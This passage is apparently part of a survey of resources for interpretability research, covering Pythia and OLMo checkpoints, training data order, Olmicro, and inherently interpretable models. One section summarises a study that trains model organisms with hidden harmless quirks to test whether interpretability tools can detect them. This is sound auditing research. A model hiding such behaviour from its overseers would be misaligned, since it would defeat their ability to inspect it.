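A less restrictive constraint may require far fewer resources. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A module just before the model's output represents the text as a sum of concepts, some with human-readable labels and some without. Each concept adds a known amount to every logit, so a researcher can see how much a concept contributed to a prediction and strengthen or suppress that concept. To get the labels, the team built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a system that annotated more than a trillion tokens of training text.

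Madsen and colleagues first trained small next-token models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, with and without the module. The amount of computation varied by up to a factor of 1,000. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The module changed the fitted exponents by a small, fixed amount, and the penalty for using it did not grow with scale. The formula predicted the loss of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model, to within 0.11 nats, or roughly a tenth of the probability given to the correct token. Results from small models also predicted three of the four interpretability measures well, all of which improved with scale.

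Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its approach requires far less computation than weight sparsity, but it also explains less. The module makes the last step before the output readable, but the network below it is still a dense transformer. A researcher who knows which concepts were active still has to find out how the model computed them. The interpretability measures also partly test what the training procedure rewarded, such as predicting the labelled concepts accurately.

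### Does the recipe determine the result?

That problem applies to every model in this section. If researchers design a model to be easy to study, they may discover only what their training recipe put there. Finke and colleagues found an example when they compared the weights of one-layer models trained on the two story collections. The TinyStories model's weights reflected a flaw in its data. Its strongest connection between two tokens ran from the start of the text to "once", and stray characters accounted for roughly 6–10% of its unusually strong connections.

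The training recipe can also determine how complicated a mechanism is. The published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trained a one-layer model only on a symbolic version of that task, and the model reached perfect accuracy with two heads. Two heads are therefore enough for the simplified task, but this result does little to explain why a model trained on ordinary text uses so many more. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) likewise warns against expecting very intricate circuits in models trained on TinyStories.

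The most systematic evidence comes from model organisms, which are existing models that safety researchers train to have a particular hidden behaviour to test whether interpretability methods can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of these from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

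The team instilled each quirk in seven ways. Six used example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh was meant to be more realistic. For the OLMo models, it added the quirk to the original preference-training data and repeated that stage. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a method for detecting quirks might find some more easily just because they were stronger.

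The training recipe still made a large difference. One of the four interpretability methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An AI investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "student" models, most of which learned a quirk by imitating the outputs of one of the original models. The success rate was 16.3% for these and 10.8% for models made with the more realistic method. No recipe consistently made quirks the easiest to identify, since the rankings changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences, although the team checked this for only one quirk.

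These experiments show that two models can behave almost identically but differ greatly in how easily a researcher can find out why they behave as they do. The experiments used harmless behaviours in existing small models, so they don't show how misleading a model trained from scratch on TinyStories would be.

Some researchers would reply that they build these models to develop methods, and that the methods can carry over to other models even if the mechanisms don't. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, hope to apply their procedure to the most capable models once someone finds a suitable way to break up dense weights. Purpose-built models can also provide a known answer to test a method against, which ordinary models lack. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories and allowed at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP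 block to be active at a time. The block's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, which a good method should recover.

Korznikov and colleagues used this to compare a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The average similarity to the true vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder's vectors and 0.465 for the autoencoder's, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder also did better in several variations of the experiment, each repeated with three seeds. This test can't be run on GPT-2 small, because nobody knows its true features.

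This is a good reason to build such models, but *The Model Organism Lottery* weakens it too, because how well a method works can also depend on how the model was built. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two methods on one layer of one small model, and the gap could differ in a model with another architecture or training set. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in many different ways and giving little weight to a result from any one of them.

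Findings, as well as methods, can carry over to ordinary models. Researchers first described induction heads in two-layer attention-only models and later found them in GPT-2 small, and the bracket-counting mistake also appeared in dense models. In both cases, researchers had to check an ordinary model to learn whether the finding carried over.

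## Pythia: many sizes, one data order, 154 checkpoints

The Pythia models are ordinary transformers trained on general English text, so researchers can use them to look for mechanisms first found in purpose-built models. EleutherAI designed the suite as an experiment with two main variables, model size and training time. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, its own collection of text from 22 sources, and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models. Within each set of eight, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each.

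No other public family offered this combination in 2023. According to Biderman and colleagues, Meta's OPT family had only two public checkpoints for some sizes, and Meta never released the training data. BLOOM had at least eight checkpoints for every size, but when training failed, its developers went back and skipped the text that had caused the failure, so the BLOOM sizes didn't all train on exactly the same text.

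### From steps to tokens

Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Multiplying this by a checkpoint's step number gives the number of tokens it was trained on.

| Checkpoint | Tokens read | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | None (random weights) | 0% |
| Step 1 | 2.1 million | under 0.001% |
| Step 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
| Step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
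| Step 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| Step 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

The first checkpoint is at step 0. The next ten are at powers of two, from step 1 to step 512, and the remaining 143 are at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

The checkpoints are closely spaced at the start, but there is only one between steps 512 and 2,000, when the models are changing quickly. Dahiya and Blondin retrained the 160M model to fill this gap, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000, and released the result as *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026). From step 2,000 onward, their model's loss stayed within 0.056 of the original's, but at step 1,000 the difference was 0.287. Researchers can therefore use the new run to see how an early change unfolds, but not to determine exactly when it happened in EleutherAI's model.

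The learning rate rises for the first 1% of training (1,430 steps) and then gradually falls to a tenth of its peak. The step-1,000 checkpoint therefore comes from a period when the updates were still getting larger. *PolyPythias* measured how much the models' internal representations shifted between checkpoints and found that the shifts roughly followed the learning rate. If a mechanism stops changing late in training, the model may have finished learning it, or the updates may have become too small to change it much.

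### Finding when a model read a sequence

EleutherAI distributes the training data as tokens, already shuffled and cut into sequences. If the sequences are numbered from zero, the model read sequence *n* at

step = ⌊*n* / 1,024⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For sequence 5,000,000, this gives step 4,883. The checkpoint at step 4,000 had not read the sequence and the one at step 5,000 had. A researcher can compare the probabilities that the two checkpoints give to the text, but the model also read about a million other sequences between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this one.

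To find *n* for a sentence, a researcher converts the sentence to tokens with Pythia's tokenizer and searches the data files. The sentence may appear many times. It may also begin in one sequence and end in the next, because EleutherAI joined documents before cutting them into sequences. Each stored sequence has 2,049 tokens, one more than the model reads, because the extra token is the correct answer for the model's last prediction.

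EleutherAI's README for Pythia, archived by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes a script called batch_viewer.py that saves the tokens from every batch between a chosen first and last step. The user must first download the shuffled data, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and merge the files with a second script. The README advises against retokenizing the Pile, since the resulting order might not match the one used in training.

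Retraining from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state. The README provides this for the final step, and researchers can request the others by email. An independent note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* (2026), found that many of the intermediate states are now online, but with inconsistent names and gaps. It recommends replaying one training step and comparing the result with the original before assuming that a run can continue exactly.

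### Is the Pile still available?

The Pile is no longer available from its original host, The Eye. One of its parts, Books3, contained about 191,000 books from a pirate website. A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline in July 2023, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*. Gizmodo reported that the group sent its takedown request to The Eye. The Eye later removed the whole Pile, as the Hugging Face user monology pointed out in *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*.

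Copies of the Pile still exist. The same user posted a full backup and a version called "pile-uncopyrighted", which leaves out Books3 and several other parts. Hyak's *The Pile* lists both versions for users of the University of Washington's computing cluster. Older code may need changes because the usual loading script doesn't work with recent versions of Hugging Face's datasets library.

For most work on Pythia, EleutherAI's tokenized files are more useful than any of these copies because they preserve the training order. But they also contain Books3 in tokenized form, so they don't solve the copyright problem for an institution that won't store it. The reduced version is safer legally, but it lacks some of the text the models were trained on, so word counts from it will be too low. Researchers also can't tell from a sequence's position in it when a model was trained on that sequence.

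### What was held fixed across sizes

All eight sizes share the same data, data order, tokenizer, batch size and number of training steps, and the same arrangement of components within each layer. Their learning-rate schedules differ only in the peak rate. Biderman and colleagues used the same batch size throughout, although standard advice called for smaller batches in small models, and reported no resulting problems with training.

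The models differ much more in shape. In this table, head size is the number of entries in each head's query and key vectors.

| Model | Parameters excluding token tables | Layers | Total heads | Head size | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 48 | 64 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 144 | 64 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 384 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 128 | 256 | 0.0003 |
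| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 384 | 128 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 80 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 1,440 | 128 | 0.00012 |

The parameter counts in the model names are a poor measure of size because they include the lookup table and the unembedding matrix, which together hold 73% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in the largest. The 160M model is a little over twice as large as the 70M model by name, but four and a half times as large when these two tables are excluded. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the count without the tables for most analyses.

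The 1B model differs from the others in more than size. It has a third as many heads as the 410M model, each four times as large, so a study that counts induction heads at each size could find a dip at 1B that is unrelated to scale. EleutherAI also trained it in a different 16-bit number format because, in the format used for the others, its loss rose sharply late in training and never recovered. The 6.9B and 12B models started from a different kind of random initialization, according to the independent note, so the initialization is a possible cause of any behaviour that appears only in those two. A steady trend across five or six sizes is much harder to explain by these differences.

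Training every size for the same number of steps creates another problem, because the smallest models get worse late in training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the standard 160M model's accuracy fell from 36.8% at step 93,000 to 32.8% at the end, while the 410M model's rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. *PolyPythias* links the decline to "saturation", a problem described in earlier work, in which a small model's vectors have too few dimensions to predict well over a large vocabulary. Comparing final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models that have passed their peak with large ones that are still improving. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison at several earlier steps.

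### Corrections and later additions

The current models are the second version of the suite. In the first, now called v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of four million tokens, twice the size used for the others. The learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the rest. v0 also had no checkpoints before step 1,000. EleutherAI retrained everything and replaced the public files at the end of March 2023. Benchmark results hardly changed, but retraining doubled the project's total processor time to about 544,000 hours.

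Papers from early 2023 may use the v0 models, which are still online. Three of the v0 sizes were trained with larger batches, so EleutherAI doubled their step labels to make the same label mean the same number of training tokens at every size. The v0 1.4B checkpoint labelled step 1,000 therefore comes from step 500. EleutherAI also renamed the models in January 2023, when it began including embedding and unembedding parameters in their sizes. The model now called 70M was originally 19M, and the 12B model was 13B.

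The deduplicated models trained on part of their data twice. EleutherAI deduplicated the Pile with a method that estimates how much two documents overlap, using a similarity threshold of 0.87. This reduced the Pile to 207 billion tokens, but the models still trained on 300 billion. Biderman and colleagues place the start of the second pass at the 207-billion-token mark, around step 98,700. By the end of training, the models had repeated about 45% of the deduplicated text.

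A comparison between the standard and deduplicated models is therefore cleanest before that step. Biderman and colleagues published scores at step 93,000 for this purpose. On LAMBADA, the deduplicated 12B model scored 69.7% and the standard one 68.4%. By the end of training, the scores were 71.0% and 70.5%. Across all their benchmarks, they found no clear benefit from removing duplicates. The suite is still useful for studying how duplicates affect memorization.

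In November 2023, EleutherAI added 14M and 31M models for researchers working on sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* shows that the 14M model has only 1.2 million parameters outside its token tables. Until February 2026, according to the independent note, the downloads named "pythia-14m" and "pythia-31m" contained models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Those names now belong to the standard models, and the old files have "deduped" added to their names. Any earlier study that used these two sizes as standard Pythia models probably used models trained on the wrong dataset.

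### PolyPythias

Biderman and colleagues considered training each model with several seeds, but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and trained one copy of each instead. The 45 *PolyPythias* runs later increased the number of seeds to ten for each size from 14M to 410M, adding almost 7,000 checkpoints. Each larger size still has only one run per dataset.

Changing the seed in these runs changes both the starting weights and the data order. It also changes the sequences themselves, because the training software shuffles the documents before joining and cutting them. A passage in the middle of a sequence in one run may be split across two in another. When results differ between seeds, researchers can't tell from the 45 runs whether the weights or the data caused the difference. The project therefore released six more 160M runs, described in EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*.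 Three change only the data order and three only the starting weights. The *PolyPythias* paper lists these runs but doesn't analyse them.

Overall performance was very similar across seeds. Accuracy on the tests the models could do at all began to rise around step 1,000. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and names, improved quickly from then until about step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes also had almost the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.99 for probe accuracy. But any two curves that start flat, rise at about the same time and level off will be highly correlated.

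Individual answers varied much more. *PolyPythias* compared each seed's multiple-choice answers with those of the original model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, possibly because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Two seeds can therefore get the same score while answering many questions differently. This matters for circuit research, which often tries to explain a model's answers to particular prompts. The mislabelled downloads also affect this result, because the original 14M and 31M models were trained on the deduplicated Pile and the new seeds on the standard one. At those sizes, every kappa value reflects a difference in dataset as well as seed.

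Two runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, had sudden increases in loss, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. To look for warning signs in the weights, the team calculated 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size and variance of the weights, and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two unstable runs entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later returned to states they had already left. These irregularities began well before the accuracy fell.

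The number of checkpoints a run spent in each state also predicted final accuracy at 410M almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). But the fit used only ten runs, two of them far from the rest, so a high R² was easy to get. At 160M, where no run failed, R² was 0.03. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction, so using it to stop bad runs early would save little computation.

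Researchers should check which seeds a study used, because an average over all ten 410M models includes two damaged ones. The damaged models are useful for studying how training fails, but including them makes normal training look more variable than it is.

### Limits today

Pythia's abilities were modest in 2023 and are far behind those of current models. Even the 12B model scores about 25% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, which is the same as guessing. It scores 22.4% on LogiQA, a four-option test of logical reasoning. It does better on simpler tasks, with about 70% accuracy both at predicting the last word of a LAMBADA passage and at answering easy science questions. Researchers can study how Pythia does these simpler tasks, but they can't use it to study how a model answers hard exam questions, because it does no better than chance on them.

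The models have a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, which rules out most questions about long documents. They were trained only on English text. They have also had no post-training, so researchers have to fine-tune a model before they can use it to study how a chatbot refuses a request or keeps up a persona.

Pythia's architecture is also dated. In every layer, the attention heads and the MLP block read the residual stream at the same time, and the layer adds both outputs to the stream. GPT-2 and the Llama models run the heads first, so the MLP block can use what the heads have copied. In Pythia, only later layers can use that information. If a circuit in Llama depends on a head passing information to an MLP block in the same layer, Pythia can't have an exact counterpart.

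## OLMo and later releases that publish the whole training process

Pythia had a single training stage on one collection of text, but developers now train most models in several stages with different data. The fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) let researchers study those stages. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the term "model flow" for all the stages, checkpoints, datasets and software that go into a model.

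A base model's training now often has three stages. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Mid-training uses a much smaller set of selected text, with more mathematics, code and question answering. Long-context extension then trains the model on long documents so that it can handle longer inputs. Post-training comes after all of these.

### From OLMo to OLMo 2

In 2024, Ai2 released the first OLMo models, a 1B-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 7B model trained on 2.5 trillion. It also released a second 7B run with the same configuration, which stopped at 2 trillion tokens. Ai2 released the checkpoints with their optimizer states and published the order of the training data in a separate file.

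Pythia's data files are already shuffled, but OLMo's are not, so the data-order file lists the sequences in the order the model read them. Each batch had 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so batch *b*, counting from zero, used entries 2,048*b* to 2,048*b* + 2,047 of that list. A short script can look up those entries and return the exact tokens.

OLMo 2 added a mid-training stage and more sizes. According to Ai2's *OLMo*, the project's code repository, the 1B and 7B models were pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens and the 13B model on 5 trillion. Ai2's *OLMo 2* gives the 32B model's total as up to 6 trillion. The batch size doubles from 1B to 7B and again from 7B to 13B, so by step 100,000 the 1B, 7B and 13B models had been trained on about 210, 420 and 840 billion tokens, respectively. Researchers comparing sizes therefore have to match checkpoints by tokens instead of steps.

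Ai2 ran mid-training three times for each of the 1B and 7B models, starting from that model's pretrained weights and using the same 50 billion tokens in a different order each time. Researchers can treat these runs as a small controlled experiment because, apart from numerical noise, any difference between two runs of the same model must come from the order of the last 1% or so of the text. Ai2 kept one of the three 1B runs as the final model, but averaged the weights of all three 7B runs. The 7B model therefore never had its final weights during training, so a researcher who finds a circuit in them should check whether each of the three runs also has it.

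### What Olmo 3 contains

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The 7B base model correctly answers 75.5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Pythia's 12B model answers under 5%. Researchers can therefore study multi-step arithmetic in a model whose training text is public.

| Stage | 7B | 32B | Released data |
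|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion | Dolma 3 Mix, from a pool of 9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion | Two runs of 100 billion, then merged | Dolmino Mix, from a pool of 2 trillion |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 100 billion | Longmino Mix, from a pool of 640 billion |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | The same three stages | Dolci datasets for each stage |

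A pool is the cleaned text Ai2 had available, and a mix is the selection it used for training. Ai2 left out some of each pool and could repeat other parts, so a researcher counting how often the model saw a fact should use the mix. Ai2 also offers samples of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training, which smaller labs can use in their own experiments.

The release includes checkpoints from every stage, training logs, and the code for cleaning and deduplicating data, training and evaluation. The checkpoint lists in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) show that step numbers restart in each stage, so "step 10,000" could mean any of three checkpoints. Pretraining ends at step 1,413,814, mid-training runs to about step 47,600, and long-context extension ends at step 11,921. For OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the same study used six intermediate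 checkpoints, 60 steps apart.

Post-training splits into three branches. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and researchers can download the model after each stage. The RL-Zero models are made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, following precise instructions, and a mixture.

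Ettinger and colleagues built the RL-Zero branch because earlier reinforcement learning research had relied on open-weight models with undisclosed training data. If such a model has already seen the test questions, even meaningless rewards can appear to improve its reasoning. For RL-Zero, Ai2 removed training prompts that overlapped with the pretraining and mid-training data.

Ai2 deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training data, so the final "base" model is not a plain text predictor. A researcher who wants to study the model before it saw this material in bulk can use the last pretraining checkpoint instead.

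The two sizes also don't form a controlled suite like Pythia. The 32B model's batches are twice as large, at about 8 million tokens, and its peak learning rate is twice as high. Ai2 stopped training the 32B model before the end of its planned learning-rate schedule, but stretched the second half of the 7B model's schedule to cover more text. A difference between the 7B and 32B models could come from any of these choices.

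Two features of Olmo 3's architecture affect circuit research. In three of every four layers, each token can attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. If a name appears 5,000 tokens back, only heads in the other layers can attend to it directly. Each layer also rescales the combined output of its heads before adding it to the residual stream, so one head's contribution depends partly on the other heads in its layer, unlike in GPT-2 small, where each head's output goes into the stream separately.

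### Google's reproduction of Olmo 3 7B

If a release is complete, another team should be able to train the same kind of model from it. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) at Google attempted this for the first two stages of training. Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 with PyTorch on graphics processors, while Google used its own training software, MaxText, and its own TPU chips.

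The team began with Ai2's step-0 checkpoint and converted it to MaxText's format. With 8,192 tokens of context, the converted and original models had the same most likely next token 98.75% of the time. The mismatches come from small numerical differences between the two systems.

The new run then followed Ai2's published loss curve through all 5.93 trillion tokens and finished at almost the same loss. The team also reports that results on held-out tests matched for both pretraining and mid-training. It separately trained a model from its own random starting weights for about 50,000 steps, or 3.5% of pretraining. The training loss was again close to Ai2's, though slightly lower, so the match probably doesn't depend on the starting weights.

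A bug in the data-loading code made the new model appear to outperform Ai2's on training loss, but held-out tests showed that the improvement came from memorization. Anyone who retrains a model to test a claim about its data needs such tests too, since a lower training loss may only mean that the model saw some text too often.

The reproduction is strong evidence that Ai2 published enough to reproduce the base model's overall performance up to the end of mid-training. It is weaker evidence that the public files alone are enough, because the post lists Ai2's team as a co-author. The Google team has written recipes for long-context extension and post-training but has not run them, so the reproduction doesn't test those parts of the release.

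Two models with matching losses may still have different circuits. In one side experiment, the Google team replaced the model's 32 attention heads per layer with 16 heads of twice the size. The loss curve matched the original's through 120 billion tokens, even though the two models' heads can't correspond one to one.

The most useful result for interpretability may be that the team could repeat part of its training run almost exactly. According to MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, the seed, the data shard and the step number determine which text the model reads. After a hardware failure in mid-training, the team repeated 127 steps, and the logged loss was identical to three decimal places. A researcher could therefore return to a checkpoint, resume training without some documents and be fairly confident that removing them caused any change.

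### Olmicro

Olmo 3's smallest model is too expensive for most labs to train repeatedly. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five much smaller models, which it presents as continuing Pythia's approach with newer technology. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 2026) describes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the five sizes and three stages of training. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, except during long-context extension, when it saved the four smaller models every 5,000 steps.

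The following figures come from *Olmicro* (Park, 2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum that summarizes Ai2's technical report. A node is a machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and the training times are estimates.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Pretraining tokens | Tokens in all stages | Node-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 8 | 2 | 423 billion | 623 billion | 1.0 |
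| 450M | 12 | 3 | 754 billion | 954 billion | 2.8 |
| 810M | 12 | 3 | 1.42 trillion | 1.62 trillion | 8.8 |
| 1.4B | 16 | 4 | 2.59 trillion | 2.79 trillion | 28 |
| 2.7B | 24 | 6 | 5.07 trillion | 5.27 trillion | 103 |

Ai2 says pretraining takes about a day on one node for the smallest model and about a week on 16 nodes for the largest. The largest scores 56.5 on Ai2's collection of benchmarks, almost the same score as SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face that trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2's largest model is weaker than some models of its size at mathematics and code. All five models can handle 64,000 tokens of context, compared with Pythia's 2,048.

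The Olmicro release includes optimizer states. Each training stage is easy to repeat separately because Ai2 lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every stage and started the next with a new optimizer, whereas in Olmo 3 the optimizer state carries over. A researcher can take any Olmicro pretraining checkpoint, run mid-training from it, and test whether the model needed the rest of pretraining to acquire some ability.

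### Size and training length in Olmicro

Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Ai2 instead pretrained each Olmicro model on 2,000 tokens per parameter, not counting parameters in the token tables, so the largest was pretrained on 12 times as many tokens as the smallest. If the final 2.7B model has a mechanism that the 275M model lacks, the cause could be its size or the additional 4.6 trillion tokens.

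The checkpoints allow a fairer but still imperfect comparison. After 400 billion tokens, the 275M model is almost finished and its learning rate is close to zero, while the 2.7B model is only 8% of the way through pretraining. Comparing the models at 200 billion tokens avoids the very end of the small model's run, but they are still at different points in their schedules. Comparing them at the same share of pretraining fixes this, but then they have seen different numbers of tokens. A finding that holds under both comparisons is much more convincing than one that holds under only one.

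The later stages, mid-training and long-context extension, use the same number of tokens at every model size, so together they account for 32% of the smallest model's tokens but only 4% of the largest's. This also complicates comparisons across sizes, and researchers who want to isolate the effect of size should probably compare checkpoints from before these stages.

The Olmicro models share an architecture and recipe, but this alone doesn't guarantee that they were trained on data in the same order, as the Pythia models were. Two checkpoints with the same token count may therefore have been trained on different text. A study that depends on data order should first compare the training batches for the model sizes it uses.

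### Attention in only a fifth of the layers

Olmicro is a hybrid model in which each block has four recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, followed by one attention layer. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it at every token, instead of attending to earlier tokens individually. This saves memory on long inputs. But once a token such as "Mary" has gone into the summary, the recurrent layer has no attention pattern to show when a later position uses it.

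Studies of circuits, such as the one for indirect object identification, usually begin with attention patterns. Olmicro has these in only two of ten layers in the 275M model and six of thirty in the 2.7B model. Even those layers are hard to interpret separately, because Olmicro relies on its recurrent layers for information about order. It has no positional encoding, which normally gives attention heads each token's position. A head that attends to the previous token may therefore depend on a recurrent layer to find it.

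Tools that work on the residual stream still apply. Researchers can patch activations between layers, train probes and sparse autoencoders, or ablate a whole recurrent layer. They can also ask new questions, such as whether an induction head in Olmicro relies on a recurrent layer for the copying that an earlier attention head would otherwise do.

Comparing two 7B models, Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, could help separate the effect of architecture from everything else. Ai2 designed Olmo Hybrid, whose architecture Olmicro builds on, for this controlled comparison. It reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 7B with 49% fewer tokens. A researcher who finds a mechanism in Olmicro but not in Pythia could check whether Olmo Hybrid also has it and Olmo 3 7B lacks it. In its release notes, Ai2 also mentions shorter architecture experiments published alongside Olmicro.

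### Other fully open releases

Several other developers publish their data and intermediate checkpoints. LLM360, a project founded to promote fully open models, released Amber in 2023. OLMoE is Ai2's mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of the many "expert" blocks in a layer. The OLMoE checkpoint counts below include only the checkpoints used in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), so the full release may contain more.

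| Release | Size | Checkpoints | Data | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 7B | 360 from pretraining | 1.3 trillion tokens, in chunks that match the checkpoints | Pretraining, with fine-tuned chat versions |
| OLMoE | 7B, of which each token uses about 1B | At least 34 from pretraining and 5 from mid-training | About 5 trillion tokens, released as a mix | Pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning |
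| SmolLM3 | 3B | Every 40,000 steps of pretraining, plus later stages | 11.2 trillion tokens from public datasets, with published proportions | Three pretraining phases, long-context extension, reasoning training, post-training |
| Apertus 1.5 | First Apertus version: 8B and 70B | Separate downloads for post-training stages | Multilingual training datasets and code | Pretraining and post-training |

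Of these models, Amber makes it easiest to identify the data a model was trained on just before a given checkpoint, because each checkpoint corresponds to one chunk of data. SmolLM3 has the most varied sequence of training stages for its size, but its pretraining checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart, nearly a third of Pythia's entire run. This makes it a poor choice for studying anything that appears early and quickly in training.

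Fully open models are also getting much larger. Marin, a project that develops its models in public, finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains that the model has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus two that are always active. Each training step covers 46 million tokens, so even checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would be 46 billion tokens apart. Ai2 seems to be moving in the same direction. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software that supports mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters, and calls it a core system behind the next Olmo.

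### What a "fully open" release can leave out

Post-training is the part most often missing from these releases. Ai2 reports that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning raised Olmicro 2.7B to 77.3% on a test of competition mathematics, but according to Park, Ai2 released neither the post-trained models nor the code. Researchers can start from the same base model but can't examine the one that got this score. Other developers have trouble finding suitable data. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public.

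The released data may also differ from what a particular model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 mixes as the actual training tokens, but Amirkhanyan and colleagues say they changed Ai2's recipe in two ways, by using the public mix and a simpler learning-rate schedule. The original 7B run therefore seems to have used a slightly different mix. The difference had no visible effect on the loss, but it could matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a particular sentence was in the model's training data.

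The fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 Think models includes long reasoning examples written by other language models, and the training data for some of those models is undisclosed. A researcher can find the example that produced a habit in Olmo 3, perhaps with Ai2's search tool OLMoTrace, but may not be able to find out what produced the same habit in the model that wrote the example.

Even with all the training files, a second run may not match the first. Ai2 later repeated the first 37,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B to fill gaps between the early checkpoints. The rerun used the same architecture and starting weights, but Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* says the results aren't identical to the original run's, because large training runs are not fully deterministic. The denser rerun of Pythia's 160M model has the same limitation.

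Few researchers can afford to repeat the larger runs. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Ai2 pretrained each Olmo 3 size only once, so researchers can't tell from the release which internal details would reappear with another seed. By contrast, a lab with one eight-processor B300 machine could pretrain the smallest Olmicro model with ten different seeds in about ten days.

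## Following a mechanism across checkpoints

Checkpoints let a researcher find out whether an attention head took on its role before, during or after the period in which the model learned the task that depends on it. A study of this kind usually goes as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and an internal measure, a number calculated from the weights or activations that should rise as the mechanism forms.
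2. Choose checkpoints spaced more closely than the expected change, including some from before it starts.
3. Measure the behaviour and the mechanism at every checkpoint.
4. Repeat the measurements on other seeds.
5. Change the training in a way that should speed up, delay or prevent the mechanism, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

The first four steps can show only that two things happened together. The fifth tests whether one caused the other, but it requires training new models, so researchers rarely do it with models of realistic size.

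### When induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) carried out the best-known study of this kind in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The behaviour was in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, which they measured like this:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

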